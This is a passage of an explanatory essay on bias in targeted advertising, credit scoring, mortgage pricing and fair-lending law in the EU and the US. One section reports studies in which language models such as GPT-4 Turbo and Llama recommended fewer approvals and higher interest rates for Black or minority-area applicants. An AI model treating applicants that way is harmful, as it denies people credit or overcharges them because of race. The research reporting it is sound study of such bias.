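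The researchers also tried splitting the budget equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Advertisers can't do this for housing or jobs, for the same reason Facebook rejected the single-sex careers campaign, but Meta could do it for them. The lower reach therefore resulted from Meta's design, and fairness didn't require it.

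Legal pressure seems to have mattered. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that it had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without a label. The test covered one product in three repetitions, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the system does much less where no court has set a target.

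The Justice Department told the court that the settlement would end on 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the numerical targets and outside reviews were terms of the settlement. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running at the same strength since then.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European complaints have focused on jobs. The campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the website Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with neutral words and pictures. Facebook showed jobs for mechanics and electricians mostly to men, and jobs for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results, and campaigners complained to the equality bodies in both countries.

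Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026) describes what followed, mostly through an interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch complainants. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish company had discriminated by sex and failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. The institute did not find discrimination by age, although the complainants had also found differences between age groups. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, Meta also acknowledged at the hearing that its software used sex, age, location and interests to choose who saw which advertisements.

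At the end of 2025 the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also decided that Meta's software discriminated unlawfully and gave the company three months to correct it. Anadolu Ajansı reported no later decision in either country.

Platforms defend such software by saying that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to click. That is a good defence for razor ads but a much weaker one for job ads, because a click measures interest, which old stereotypes may have shaped, and is weak evidence of whether someone could do the job.

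### Higher prices, bad products and missed loans

Besides jobs and homes, ordinary goods can raise problems if companies use the same technology to set prices. Suppose a shop sends a $10 discount to people who live near a rival shop, and most rivals are in wealthy neighbourhoods. Poorer customers will pay more on average, although the shop never recorded anyone's income and its data on shops and addresses are accurate. As with the careers campaign, the skew comes from competition, so more accurate records would not remove it.

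The loss on a pair of shoes is small. If an insurer used the same method to price cover that people must have, the extra cost would add up, as it did with the missed weekly coupons. But different prices can also help people with less money. A student discount skews prices by age, and abolishing it might just mean students buy less.

When a product is harmful, the people who see the advertisement are the ones who lose. Lambrecht and Tucker give predatory loans as an example of something society might not want advertised to some people. Suppose a lender charges $45 to borrow $300 for two weeks. Someone who cannot repay and renews the loan for six months will pay 13 fees, or $585, and still owe the $300. People who are short of money are probably the most likely to click, so software that predicts clicks accurately will target them.

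Equal delivery is a poor remedy here. If an advertisement for a bad loan would have reached 1,000 people in a poor neighbourhood and 200 in a rich one, showing it to 1,000 in each would remove the skew but expose 800 more people to the loan. Betting advertisements could also reach men and women of every race in proportion, leaving no racial or gender skew to remove, and still go mainly to people who are trying to stop gambling. A regulator who wants to protect these people has to restrict the product or its advertising.

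Skewed advertising for fair credit can do harm, much as it can for jobs, but the harm is harder to see. Suppose a lender's advertisement reaches 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, where the groups are the same size and equally creditworthy. In each group, 5% of the people reached apply, and the lender approves 60% of the applicants. Group A gets 240 loans and group B gets 60. The approval rates are identical, so an auditor who examines the applications will find nothing wrong. If the advertisement had reached 5,000 people in each group, both would have received 150 loans.

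The people who never applied are missing from the lender's records altogether. This is a more severe form of the selective labels problem, in which the bank at least knows whom it refused. A model trained on these records would have four times as many borrowers from group A as from group B, and balancing them would not bring back the 90 loans that group B missed. (The United States has a rule against discouraging people from applying for credit, but how far it reaches into advertising is a separate question.)

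Whether those 90 people were harmed depends on what they did instead. Some may have found an equally good loan at their own bank. Others may have borrowed on worse terms, perhaps because the only loan advertised to them was an expensive one. A $10,000 loan repaid monthly over five years costs about $2,100 more at 15% interest than at 8%. Others may not have borrowed at all because they assumed that no lender would accept them.

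"Marketing" is therefore too broad a category for deciding how much skew to accept, because the harm from a skew depends on what is advertised. Meta already treats ads for housing, jobs and credit separately, and it planned to add insurance and other financial products in 2025. Which ads belong on that list is still open to argument. Information about science careers is not a job offer, and colleges are not on the list, although Imana and colleagues cite earlier evidence of bias in how college ads are delivered.

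## Lending, where errors and exclusion are costly

People who see a fair loan advertised and apply for it still have to pass a credit check, which usually relies on a model's estimate of whether they will repay. The strongest reason to work on lending data is that lenders know too little about some applicants. Giving every group equal weight in the data does not fix that, and in the best test so far it made almost no difference.

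### From application to price

A mortgage applicant states an income and the amount they want to borrow. The lender then asks a credit bureau for the applicant's credit file, a record of past and present loans and credit cards. A scoring model turns the file into a credit score. It looks mainly at the number of accounts, how long the person has had them, past defaults, how much credit is in use, and the mix of loan types. Blattner and Nelson (2021) explain in *How Costly is Noise?* that such scores usually predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The score is the predicted odds of repayment on a more convenient scale:

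score = a + b × log(odds of repayment)

Suppose the makers choose a and b so that a score of 600 means the odds of repayment are 15 to 1, and every additional 40 points doubles those odds. A score of 640 then means odds of 30 to 1, or about a 3% chance of default.

The lender compares the score with a cut-off. It also checks other figures, such as the applicant's monthly debts relative to income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If it approves the loan, it sets an interest rate, and riskier borrowers usually pay more. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited starts from the share of the loan it expects to lose:

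expected loss rate = (1/P₀) × sum over all months t of f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ)

Here P₀ is the amount lent, f(t) is the chance of default in month t, Pₜ is what the borrower would still owe, and Rₜ is what the lender would recover. Suppose a $10,000 loan could default in only one month, and the chance of default that month is 10%. If it defaulted, the borrower would still owe $6,000 and the lender would recover $1,000. The expected loss rate is 0.1 × ($6,000 − $1,000) ÷ $10,000, or 5%.

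Besides wrongly refusing or approving loans, a lender can harm borrowers by charging too much. An overpriced loan still counts as a success in approval statistics. But a borrower who pays 7% instead of 6% on a $300,000 mortgage over 30 years pays about $197 more a month and $71,000 more in total. The higher payments also make default more likely.

Whether a decision is "wrong" here depends on the risk at the time it was made. Approving someone with a 2% chance of default is usually right, even if they later lose their job and default.

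In 2023, American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, *Hidden in the Reasons*, 2026). According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gaps in refusals. Risk factors missing from the researchers' data explain at least some of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. This suggests that lenders now seldom treat equally risky applicants differently by race. But the comparison takes credit scores as given, and the scores may be less accurate for some groups.

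### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson tested the accuracy of a widely used credit score on American mortgage applicants, using the credit files of 50 million people. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. To find out how risky the rejected applicants were, they checked whether they fell behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

Their main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repaid above a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

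A less accurate score can exclude good borrowers even if it is calibrated and nobody is prejudiced. Suppose 100 applicants have detailed files, and the lender can see that 50 of them have a 95% chance of repaying and 50 have a 65% chance. If it requires at least a 90% chance, it approves the first 50. Another 100 applicants have the same mix of risks but thin files, with few accounts or a short history, so the score puts only 70% of them in the correct half. The 50 who look safe are 35 people with a 95% chance and 15 with a 65% chance. Their average chance of repaying is 86%, so the lender refuses all 100 applicants, including the 50 with a 95% chance.

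If the lender required only 85%, it would approve 50 people from each group. All its decisions about people with detailed files would be correct, but it would wrongly refuse 15 people with thin files and wrongly approve another 15. Better information would then change which people get loans, but not how many.

Defaults are harder to predict for people with thin credit files. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. A serious past default also made later defaults harder to predict, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have one on file. Differences like these explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps.

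The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some lenders may not report missed payments, or that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict. They added records of payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often miss, but this did not narrow the gap.

The researchers also built their own models from the files of about 365,000 applicants, 23% of whom belonged to minorities. They trained separate models for each group, then tried reweighting the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither method did much to reduce the gap in accuracy. The sample already contained more than 80,000 minority applicants, so the problem was too little information about each person rather than too few examples. In the earlier example of the farming villages, more records helped because the existing columns showed what set farmers apart.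 Here many of the entries are missing, and giving a thin file more weight does not fill them in.

Blattner and Nelson simulated a mortgage market to estimate the value of better information. At baseline, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Making credit scores equally precise for both groups raised minority approvals by eight percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer wrong refusals. Approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because better scores also prevented wrong approvals.

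These estimates come from a model with simplifying assumptions, such as perfect competition between lenders, and the main results concern people refinancing a mortgage. They are still the best evidence that better data could widen access to credit. The researchers also found little sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the condition for bias reversal. Among borrowers who barely qualified, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted.

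The simulation does not show how to get the missing information, and refusing loans to applicants with thin credit files keeps them from building a longer credit history. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner suggests the kind of trial lending described earlier, which some online lenders already practise. Trial lending adds information that cannot be obtained by reweighting existing data.

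### Who gains from a better model

Lenders can also extract more information from their existing files by using a more flexible model. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines who would benefit, comparing a traditional statistical model with machine learning on about 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. None of the models in the main comparison used race as an input. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers report that the machine-learning model gave lower risk estimates than the traditional one for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers and about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

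One possible reason is that the new model inferred people's race from other features, and another is that it captured more complicated patterns of risk. A traditional model might add a fixed amount of risk for a low income and another for a small deposit. A flexible model can learn that having both adds much more risk than the sum of the two. People with both will then look riskier, and people with only one will look safer. If Black borrowers more often have both, fewer of them will gain, even if the model does not infer race.

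The researchers separated the explanations by first adding race to the traditional model and then replacing that model with a flexible one. Adding race produced less than 10% of the total improvement in accuracy. Most of the unequal effect therefore seems to come from the model's flexibility, and removing proxies for race would probably do little to reduce it.

When the researchers then simulated lenders' decisions, machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get approved but widened the differences in interest rates, both between and within racial groups. Whether the new model seems to have helped therefore depends on whether one checks approvals or prices. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* describes a similar split in actual lending, where automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost.

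The two results need not matter equally. A family that gets a mortgage at a slightly higher rate may be much better off than one that gets none. But the mortgage does the family little good if the rate is too high for them to keep up the payments.

### What leaving out race and sex did

Coots and colleagues had the full set of information a lender used to set its prices, which researchers rarely get. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Software made every decision and did not use race or sex, because US law forbids this.

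Their test compares a lender's profits across groups. If the lender prices loans accurately, borrowers who are more likely to default pay enough extra interest to cover the losses, so its return should be about the same for every group. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender is charging that group too much for its risk. The APR in the table is the annual cost of a loan, including fees. The last two columns estimate what would happen if the model could use race and sex.

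| Group | Default rate | Average APR | Lender's annual return | Change in approval rate | Change in APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White borrowers | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% | +1.5 points | little change |

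Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest rate. Black borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers, but not high enough to cover the higher losses on their loans.

A willingness to accept lower returns on safer loans would not explain the gaps, because men and Black borrowers were riskier and the lender was aiming for higher returns from them. Nor would these borrowers being better at turning down expensive offers, because similar gaps remained when the researchers simulated everyone accepting the first offer.

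The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. The lender's prices suggested the same errors, since at any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. When the researchers added race and sex as inputs, the predictions became calibrated for every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so an engineer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen no reason to add them.

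Using race and sex in this way would be illegal, and it isn't obvious that everyone should want it. The correction would bring women more approvals at about the same price, but Black borrowers would get fewer approvals and higher prices. People who want equally risky borrowers to pay the same should support it, whereas people who mainly want to narrow the racial wealth gap might prefer to keep the error. But some of the Black borrowers who benefit from the error will default on their loans, and defaults can leave a group worse off.

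Coots and colleagues suggest that the permitted data may omit something relevant, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in a bad month. If lenders could record it, they might correct the prices without using race or sex, but nobody yet knows which information they would need.

The audit covers one lender, and the researchers had to use race and sex inferred from names and addresses. The profit test can also miss discrimination in approvals. If a lender rejected half of its Black applicants at random and charged the rest a fair price, its returns would still look equal across racial groups.

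### Language models as underwriters

Credit models learn from repayment records, but lenders have begun to consider using language models, which learn mostly from general text, for parts of the same work. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

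The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were wider for people with weaker credit. For a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and an average-sized mortgage of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

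All eight models in the study suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, though one of the Llama models approved everyone and another nearly everyone. When the researchers replaced race with names that most people associate with Black or white Americans, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for the interest rate.

GPT-4 Turbo suggested similar interest rates for Black and white borrowers with similar credit when it wasn't told their race, but substantially higher rates for Black borrowers when it was. Extra risk does not seem to justify the higher rates, since Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of 1,000 approved mortgages were about equally likely to fall behind on payments. Leaving out race therefore improved these recommendations, although it made the online lender's prices less accurate. The effects probably differed because the online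 lender's model would have learned from repayment records how race related to default, whereas the language model was using associations from elsewhere.

When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in rates fell by about 60%, to 0.14 points. Telling it to obey fair-lending laws reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the rate gap by about 30%.

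Agarwal and colleagues had less success with instructions. They started with 8,373 applications that real lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one, they made a second version with the same finances but the details of a nearby, mostly white area with similar incomes. The prompt gave the area's minority percentage but not the applicant's race. They tested four small open models, each with a plain prompt and with three kinds of anti-bias instruction.

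With the plain prompt, three of the four models refused the minority-area version noticeably more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the others. The instructions did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

The fourth model, from Mistral, refused the two versions almost equally often. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area version. An auditor who compared only approval rates would have missed this difference. Reasons matter because applicants can use them to learn what to fix before they apply again.

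It isn't clear why instructions worked in one study and not the other. The studies used different models and signalled race differently. Agarwal and colleagues also used only applications that real lenders had refused, and Bowen and colleagues found the widest gaps among riskier loans. Both studies tested models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in current ones. The practical lesson probably still holds. A lender that rents a language model cannot rebalance the training data, but it can remove names and neighbourhoods from the prompt and test the model's decisions, prices and reasons.

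### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that trains its own model can also look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves its business equally well but has a smaller gap between groups. In US disparate impact cases, a rejected applicant has been able to win by producing such an alternative, though the rule changes of 2026 may have limited this under credit law.

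Such models exist because two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 80 in A and 60 in B would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: good and bad loans approved | 76 and 8 | 70 and 3 |
| Group B: good and bad loans approved | 42 and 2 | 48 and 7 |
| Total good and bad loans | 118 and 10 | 118 and 10 |
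| Approval rates, A and B | 84% and 44% | 73% and 55% |

If the loans are all the same size and price, the lender earns the same from both models, but the second cuts the gap in approval rates from 40 points to 18.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that businesses should have to make a reasonable effort to find it. In the earlier tests on tables of records, for example, correcting the data halved the gap between age groups in loan default predictions with almost no loss of accuracy. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) randomly generated alternatives to existing models. Some had smaller gaps between groups on new data, sometimes with no loss to the user.

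They also worked out the limits of such a search, which are partly arithmetic. In the example, a perfect model would approve 80 people from group A and 60 from group B, a gap of 20 points. Each mistake can narrow the gap by at most one point, so a model that makes ten mistakes cannot have a gap below ten points. The two models above make 32 mistakes each, so the arithmetic would allow a gap of zero. Most real credit models are far from perfect, which leaves room to narrow the gap. Laufer and colleagues prove that models with smaller gaps exist in most reasonable settings.

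Finding the best model is harder. They show that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time. They argue that this should rarely matter, because a lender can find a better model without finding the best one.

It is also hard to prove in court that an alternative is better. Suppose an applicant's lawyers propose a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old records, plus every recent applicant. The rule makes no mistakes on the old records and leaves no gap in approval rates among the recent applicants, but it is useless for deciding about the next person. Engineers normally catch such tricks by testing on held-back data, which a court doesn't have. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition of a better alternative is enough, and that courts must judge whether an alternative is likely to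 work in future, partly by how complicated it is.

Narrowing the gap in approval rates also reduces skew without necessarily reducing harm. In the table, the second model gives group B six more good loans than the first, but also five more bad ones. With the gains and losses used in the simulations of delayed impact, group B's average credit score would be lower than under the first model.

Laufer and colleagues assume that the training data and the outcome being predicted are fixed, though they note that an applicant could challenge both in court. For people with little credit history, challenging the data may be more useful than searching for another model, because a search through models trained on the same sparse records adds no information about them.

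## Whether the law regulates the data or the outcome

The law determines whether an applicant can challenge a lender's data, its decisions or both. The EU's AI Act puts its main rule on bias in an article about data. American credit law long focused on who got loans and let lenders choose their own data, until a federal regulator abandoned that approach in 2026.

### A data duty that depends on harm

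Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train and test systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" and that have, as far as possible, no mistakes or gaps, judged by what the system is for. The data must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

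A bank that lends only in Portugal therefore doesn't need Finnish borrowers in its records, and no bank needs equal numbers of men and women or equal repayment rates. The summary above the text has no legal force. In it, the Commission leaves out the qualifiers and says data must be representative and free of errors. Someone who read only the summary might think the EU had adopted the strictest form of the data-first aim.

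Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them, but only for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, damage their fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Too few women in a set of heart records would probably count, but too many white backgrounds in a photo collection normally would not. To tell which biases count, a developer has to work out how the system will affect people. Chhun and colleagues' discussion paper on fairness in finance concludes that this duty can really only concern a system's outputs, although the article refers to datasets.

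They are right about the purpose of the duty, but much of the work still involves the data. Developers must consider where their data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. Considering what the data were supposed to measure might have led the makers of the software that chose patients for extra care to question using cost as a measure of need.

Nobody has yet set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". European standards bodies are working on technical standards for the Act, but Chhun and colleagues report that the work is late and unlikely to cover problems specific to finance.

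### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. It lists software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, because a bad score can cut someone off from services they need. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes examples such as scores for mortgages and consumer loans, and scores that a credit agency sells to a landlord or telephone company. Fraud detection software is excluded, as are systems used only for less essential credit, such as travel loans and premium credit cards.

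Personalised marketing is not high-risk under the credit heading if it plays no part in judging whether a customer is creditworthy, so a shop can send coupons to runners without meeting Article 10. But targeted job advertisements are on the high-risk list because they affect who hears about a vacancy and who applies. This matches the distinction between job advertisements and razor advertisements, and it means that duties about data under the Act depend first on likely harm.

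Some of the draft's exclusions are odd. It covers a job advertisement only if it concerns an actual vacancy, so it would probably exclude the campaign for science careers that reached more men than women. It would probably also exclude a lender's personalised loan offers, even if they reached one group four times as often as another. Overpriced loans can do serious harm, but the draft excludes software that only sets interest rates unless it is part of a system that also assesses creditworthiness.

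### What changed in July 2026

Lenders do not have to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start date for credit scoring and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before the new date are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

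The same regulation made it easier to test for bias. EU privacy law normally forbids companies from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends the exception to developers and users of all AI systems and models.

To meet the conditions, a company must show that it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also restrict access to the data it uses, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers restored the test of "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital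 Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a allows companies to check for bias but doesn't require them to. An online shop, for example, may check whether its discounts go mostly to one ethnic group. But a company that wants to check may not have the data. In workshops with French banks and insurers, Chhun and colleagues found that most collected little beyond customers' sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance. To check for ethnic bias, a bank that has never recorded ethnic origin would have to ask its customers or guess.

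### Choosing a measure to fit the use

Chhun and colleagues offer banks a way to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. They wrote their paper for public consultation in July 2026, and it is not the French supervisor's official position.

A bank should first ask whether the law requires equal selection rates. One paper finds no such requirement for finance in French or EU law. In the 2011 Test-Achats case, the EU's top court barred insurers from setting prices by sex, but this restricts a model's inputs, not its outputs, so men and women can still pay different premiums on average. An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size affects risk. It may not charge tall people more, because that would affect mostly men and height doesn't predict how they drive.

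Next, the bank should ask whether the groups differ in risk. If they do, equal selection rates are a poor fit, and the right measure depends on which mistake the bank most wants to avoid. If that is lending to people who will default, it should check that approved borrowers repay equally often in each group, and if it is refusing good borrowers, it should compare the groups' true positive rates.

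European law does not settle which mistake is worse. Under the consumer credit directives, the main danger is a loan the borrower cannot repay, whereas the AI Act puts more weight on wrongly denying people credit. In the earlier example of 50 extra loans to group B, the main issue under the directives is the 25 borrowers who would default, while under the AI Act it is the 25 who would repay.

The paper favours correcting the data if several models will use them, but a bank that buys a finished model may only be able to adjust the cut-offs.

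Comparing the gap in a model's outputs with the gap in its data can also help. Suppose 90% of women and 80% of men repaid their loans, but the model approves 90% of women and only 70% of men. The model has doubled the gap, so the bank should look at its training or cut-off. If the model approves 80% of men, it has only reproduced the gap, and any correction should start with the records. But this test will mislead the bank if label bias produced the recorded gap.

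### Disparate impact, step by step

Disparate impact cases begin with outcomes. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000, and 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A meet this requirement, compared with 400 of 1,000 from group B.

The applicants must first show that the bank's rule causes a disparity. American agencies have often used the four-fifths rule, which comes from employment guidelines and treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Group B's rate is 67% of group A's, so the bank needs to explain the disparity.

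The bank can then defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. It might show, for example, that people with low incomes default more often. If the bank succeeds, the applicants can still win by proposing a less harmful alternative that serves the need equally well. They might suggest a limit on debt payments as a share of income. If that limit predicts default just as well and passes 540 people from group A and 460 from group B, the bank should have used it.

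None of these steps depends on whether the bank's data were balanced, so a rule can fail even if every record is accurate, and a model trained on very skewed data can pass if its results are even enough. The data may still come up when the bank defends itself. If extra care is meant to help the sick, a hospital could hardly justify sending it to expensive patients by showing that its software predicts cost accurately.

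The four-fifths rule is a crude first test. Chhun and colleagues point out that it has no scientific basis and rarely detects anything when most applicants are approved. If a lender approves 95% of one group, it can approve as few as 76% of another and still pass, even though it refuses the second group almost five times as often.

### When the correction is discrimination

The ban on disparate treatment concerns the reasons for a decision, and it can rule out the most direct ways of correcting a skew. A bank that lowers its cut-off for group B to equalise approval rates treats applicants differently because of their group. For the same reason, the online lender that overestimated women's risk couldn't add sex to its model to correct the error.

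Reweighting the training data is harder to classify. The lender uses people's race or sex to build the model, but the finished model does not use either to assess applicants. The same is true when a lender compares several models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. These methods look legally safer than separate cut-offs, though someone could still object that the lender chose the model because of race.

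A lender may therefore be liable both for a gap and for the way it closes the gap. The usual solution is to find better information or a better rule that applies to everyone, such as the limit on debt payments.

### The rewrite of Regulation B

The main American law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies it through rules called Regulation B. The bureau proposed a major rewrite of these rules on 13 November 2025 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rewrite as proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The official publication date is 22 April 2026, and the effective date is 21 July 2026 (congress.wiki, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

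The rule removes the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, and states that the Act does not allow such claims. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the ban now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate, and no longer on the impression a lender leaves or on encouragement aimed at other groups. A lender whose encouraging advertisements mostly reach one group would therefore face little legal risk under the ban.

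The third change concerns special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise be refused credit or get worse terms. Lenders could previously aim these at a protected group, for example by offering Black first-time buyers help with a deposit. The new rule bars or restricts for-profit lenders' use of traits such as race, sex or religion to choose beneficiaries (examples from Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

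The bureau's legal argument is that the Act, unlike some other discrimination laws, contains no language that provides for liability based on effects, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* reports. The bureau also notes that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate impact claims under every discrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). When the court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on a phrase about making homes "otherwise" unavailable, which it took to refer to results and which the credit law lacks.

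The policy argument appears in Executive Order 14281, signed by President Trump on 23 April 2025, which directs agencies to stop using disparate impact. It argues that companies afraid of being sued over unequal results will start considering race to even them out. This worry is reasonable, because equalising approval rates can mean making many loans that end in default. The changes also follow a consistent principle, that a lender should not decide for or against anyone because of race or sex and should not be liable for results it did not intend.

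Critics reply that the bureau has misread the law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted disparate impact in lending for 50 years. The regulation had referred to it since 1977, citing evidence that Congress intended an effects test. Critics can also answer the worry about racial balancing, because the test never required equal results. A lender wins if its rule serves a real need and nobody can show a less harmful way to meet it.

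On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the bureau in federal court to stop the changes. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, they say that the old discouragement rule stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when they opened branches or advertised, and that special purpose programs help to undo past discrimination. A colleague of their lawyers adds that discrimination persists in disguised forms in the age of AI. The announcement also says that applicants of colour are refused mortgages more often than other applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. This is weaker support, because recorded risk factors explain most of the gap in refusals. The stronger argument is that a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, so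 a test of intent will usually miss the problem.

The statute's wording seems to support the bureau, although its history supports the critics. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous law. The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage applicants may still be able to bring disparate-impact claims under that act.

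If the rule survives, federal regulation of other loans will mostly require lenders to avoid using race, sex and deliberate stand-ins for them. It won't require representative data or hold lenders responsible for unintended results.

### Massachusetts and a student lender

States can still act under their own laws. On 10 July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its use of AI models to decide who got loans and on what terms. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the state Attorney General's Office accuses the company of failing to test its models for disparate impact and of training them on arbitrary human decisions. Earnest also used "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early in a three-stage process, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm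 for $2.5M* (2025).

Another complaint concerned the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans (Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* summarises the allegations). Suppose two graduates have the same income and credit history, but 12% of borrowers from the first graduate's college default, compared with 3% from the second's. A model that uses this rate will score the first graduate lower because other people defaulted. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, they will be refused loans more often.

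The state therefore objected to both the data and the results. Training on arbitrary decisions means training on faulty labels. The default rates may have been accurate, in which case the problem would have shown up only in who was refused. The settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed system for governing its models, as DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case shows what one state will pursue but doesn't establish what the law forbids.

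### What each kind of duty misses

An AI system can meet legal requirements for its training data and still cause harm. Suppose a bank's records include every group in proportion and show correctly who repaid. The bank would have a good case that it complies with Article 10 of the EU AI Act, but it could still refuse creditworthy applicants because they have little credit history. It could also set a cut-off score that excludes people who would repay, and inspecting the training data would not reveal this.

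Other European rules cover some of this gap. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though Chhun and colleagues warn that people tend to trust a computer's recommendation too much. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. But a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, and rarely has the data to prove a pattern of discrimination. A data duty has an advantage here because a regulator can inspect a developer's records before anyone has been refused.

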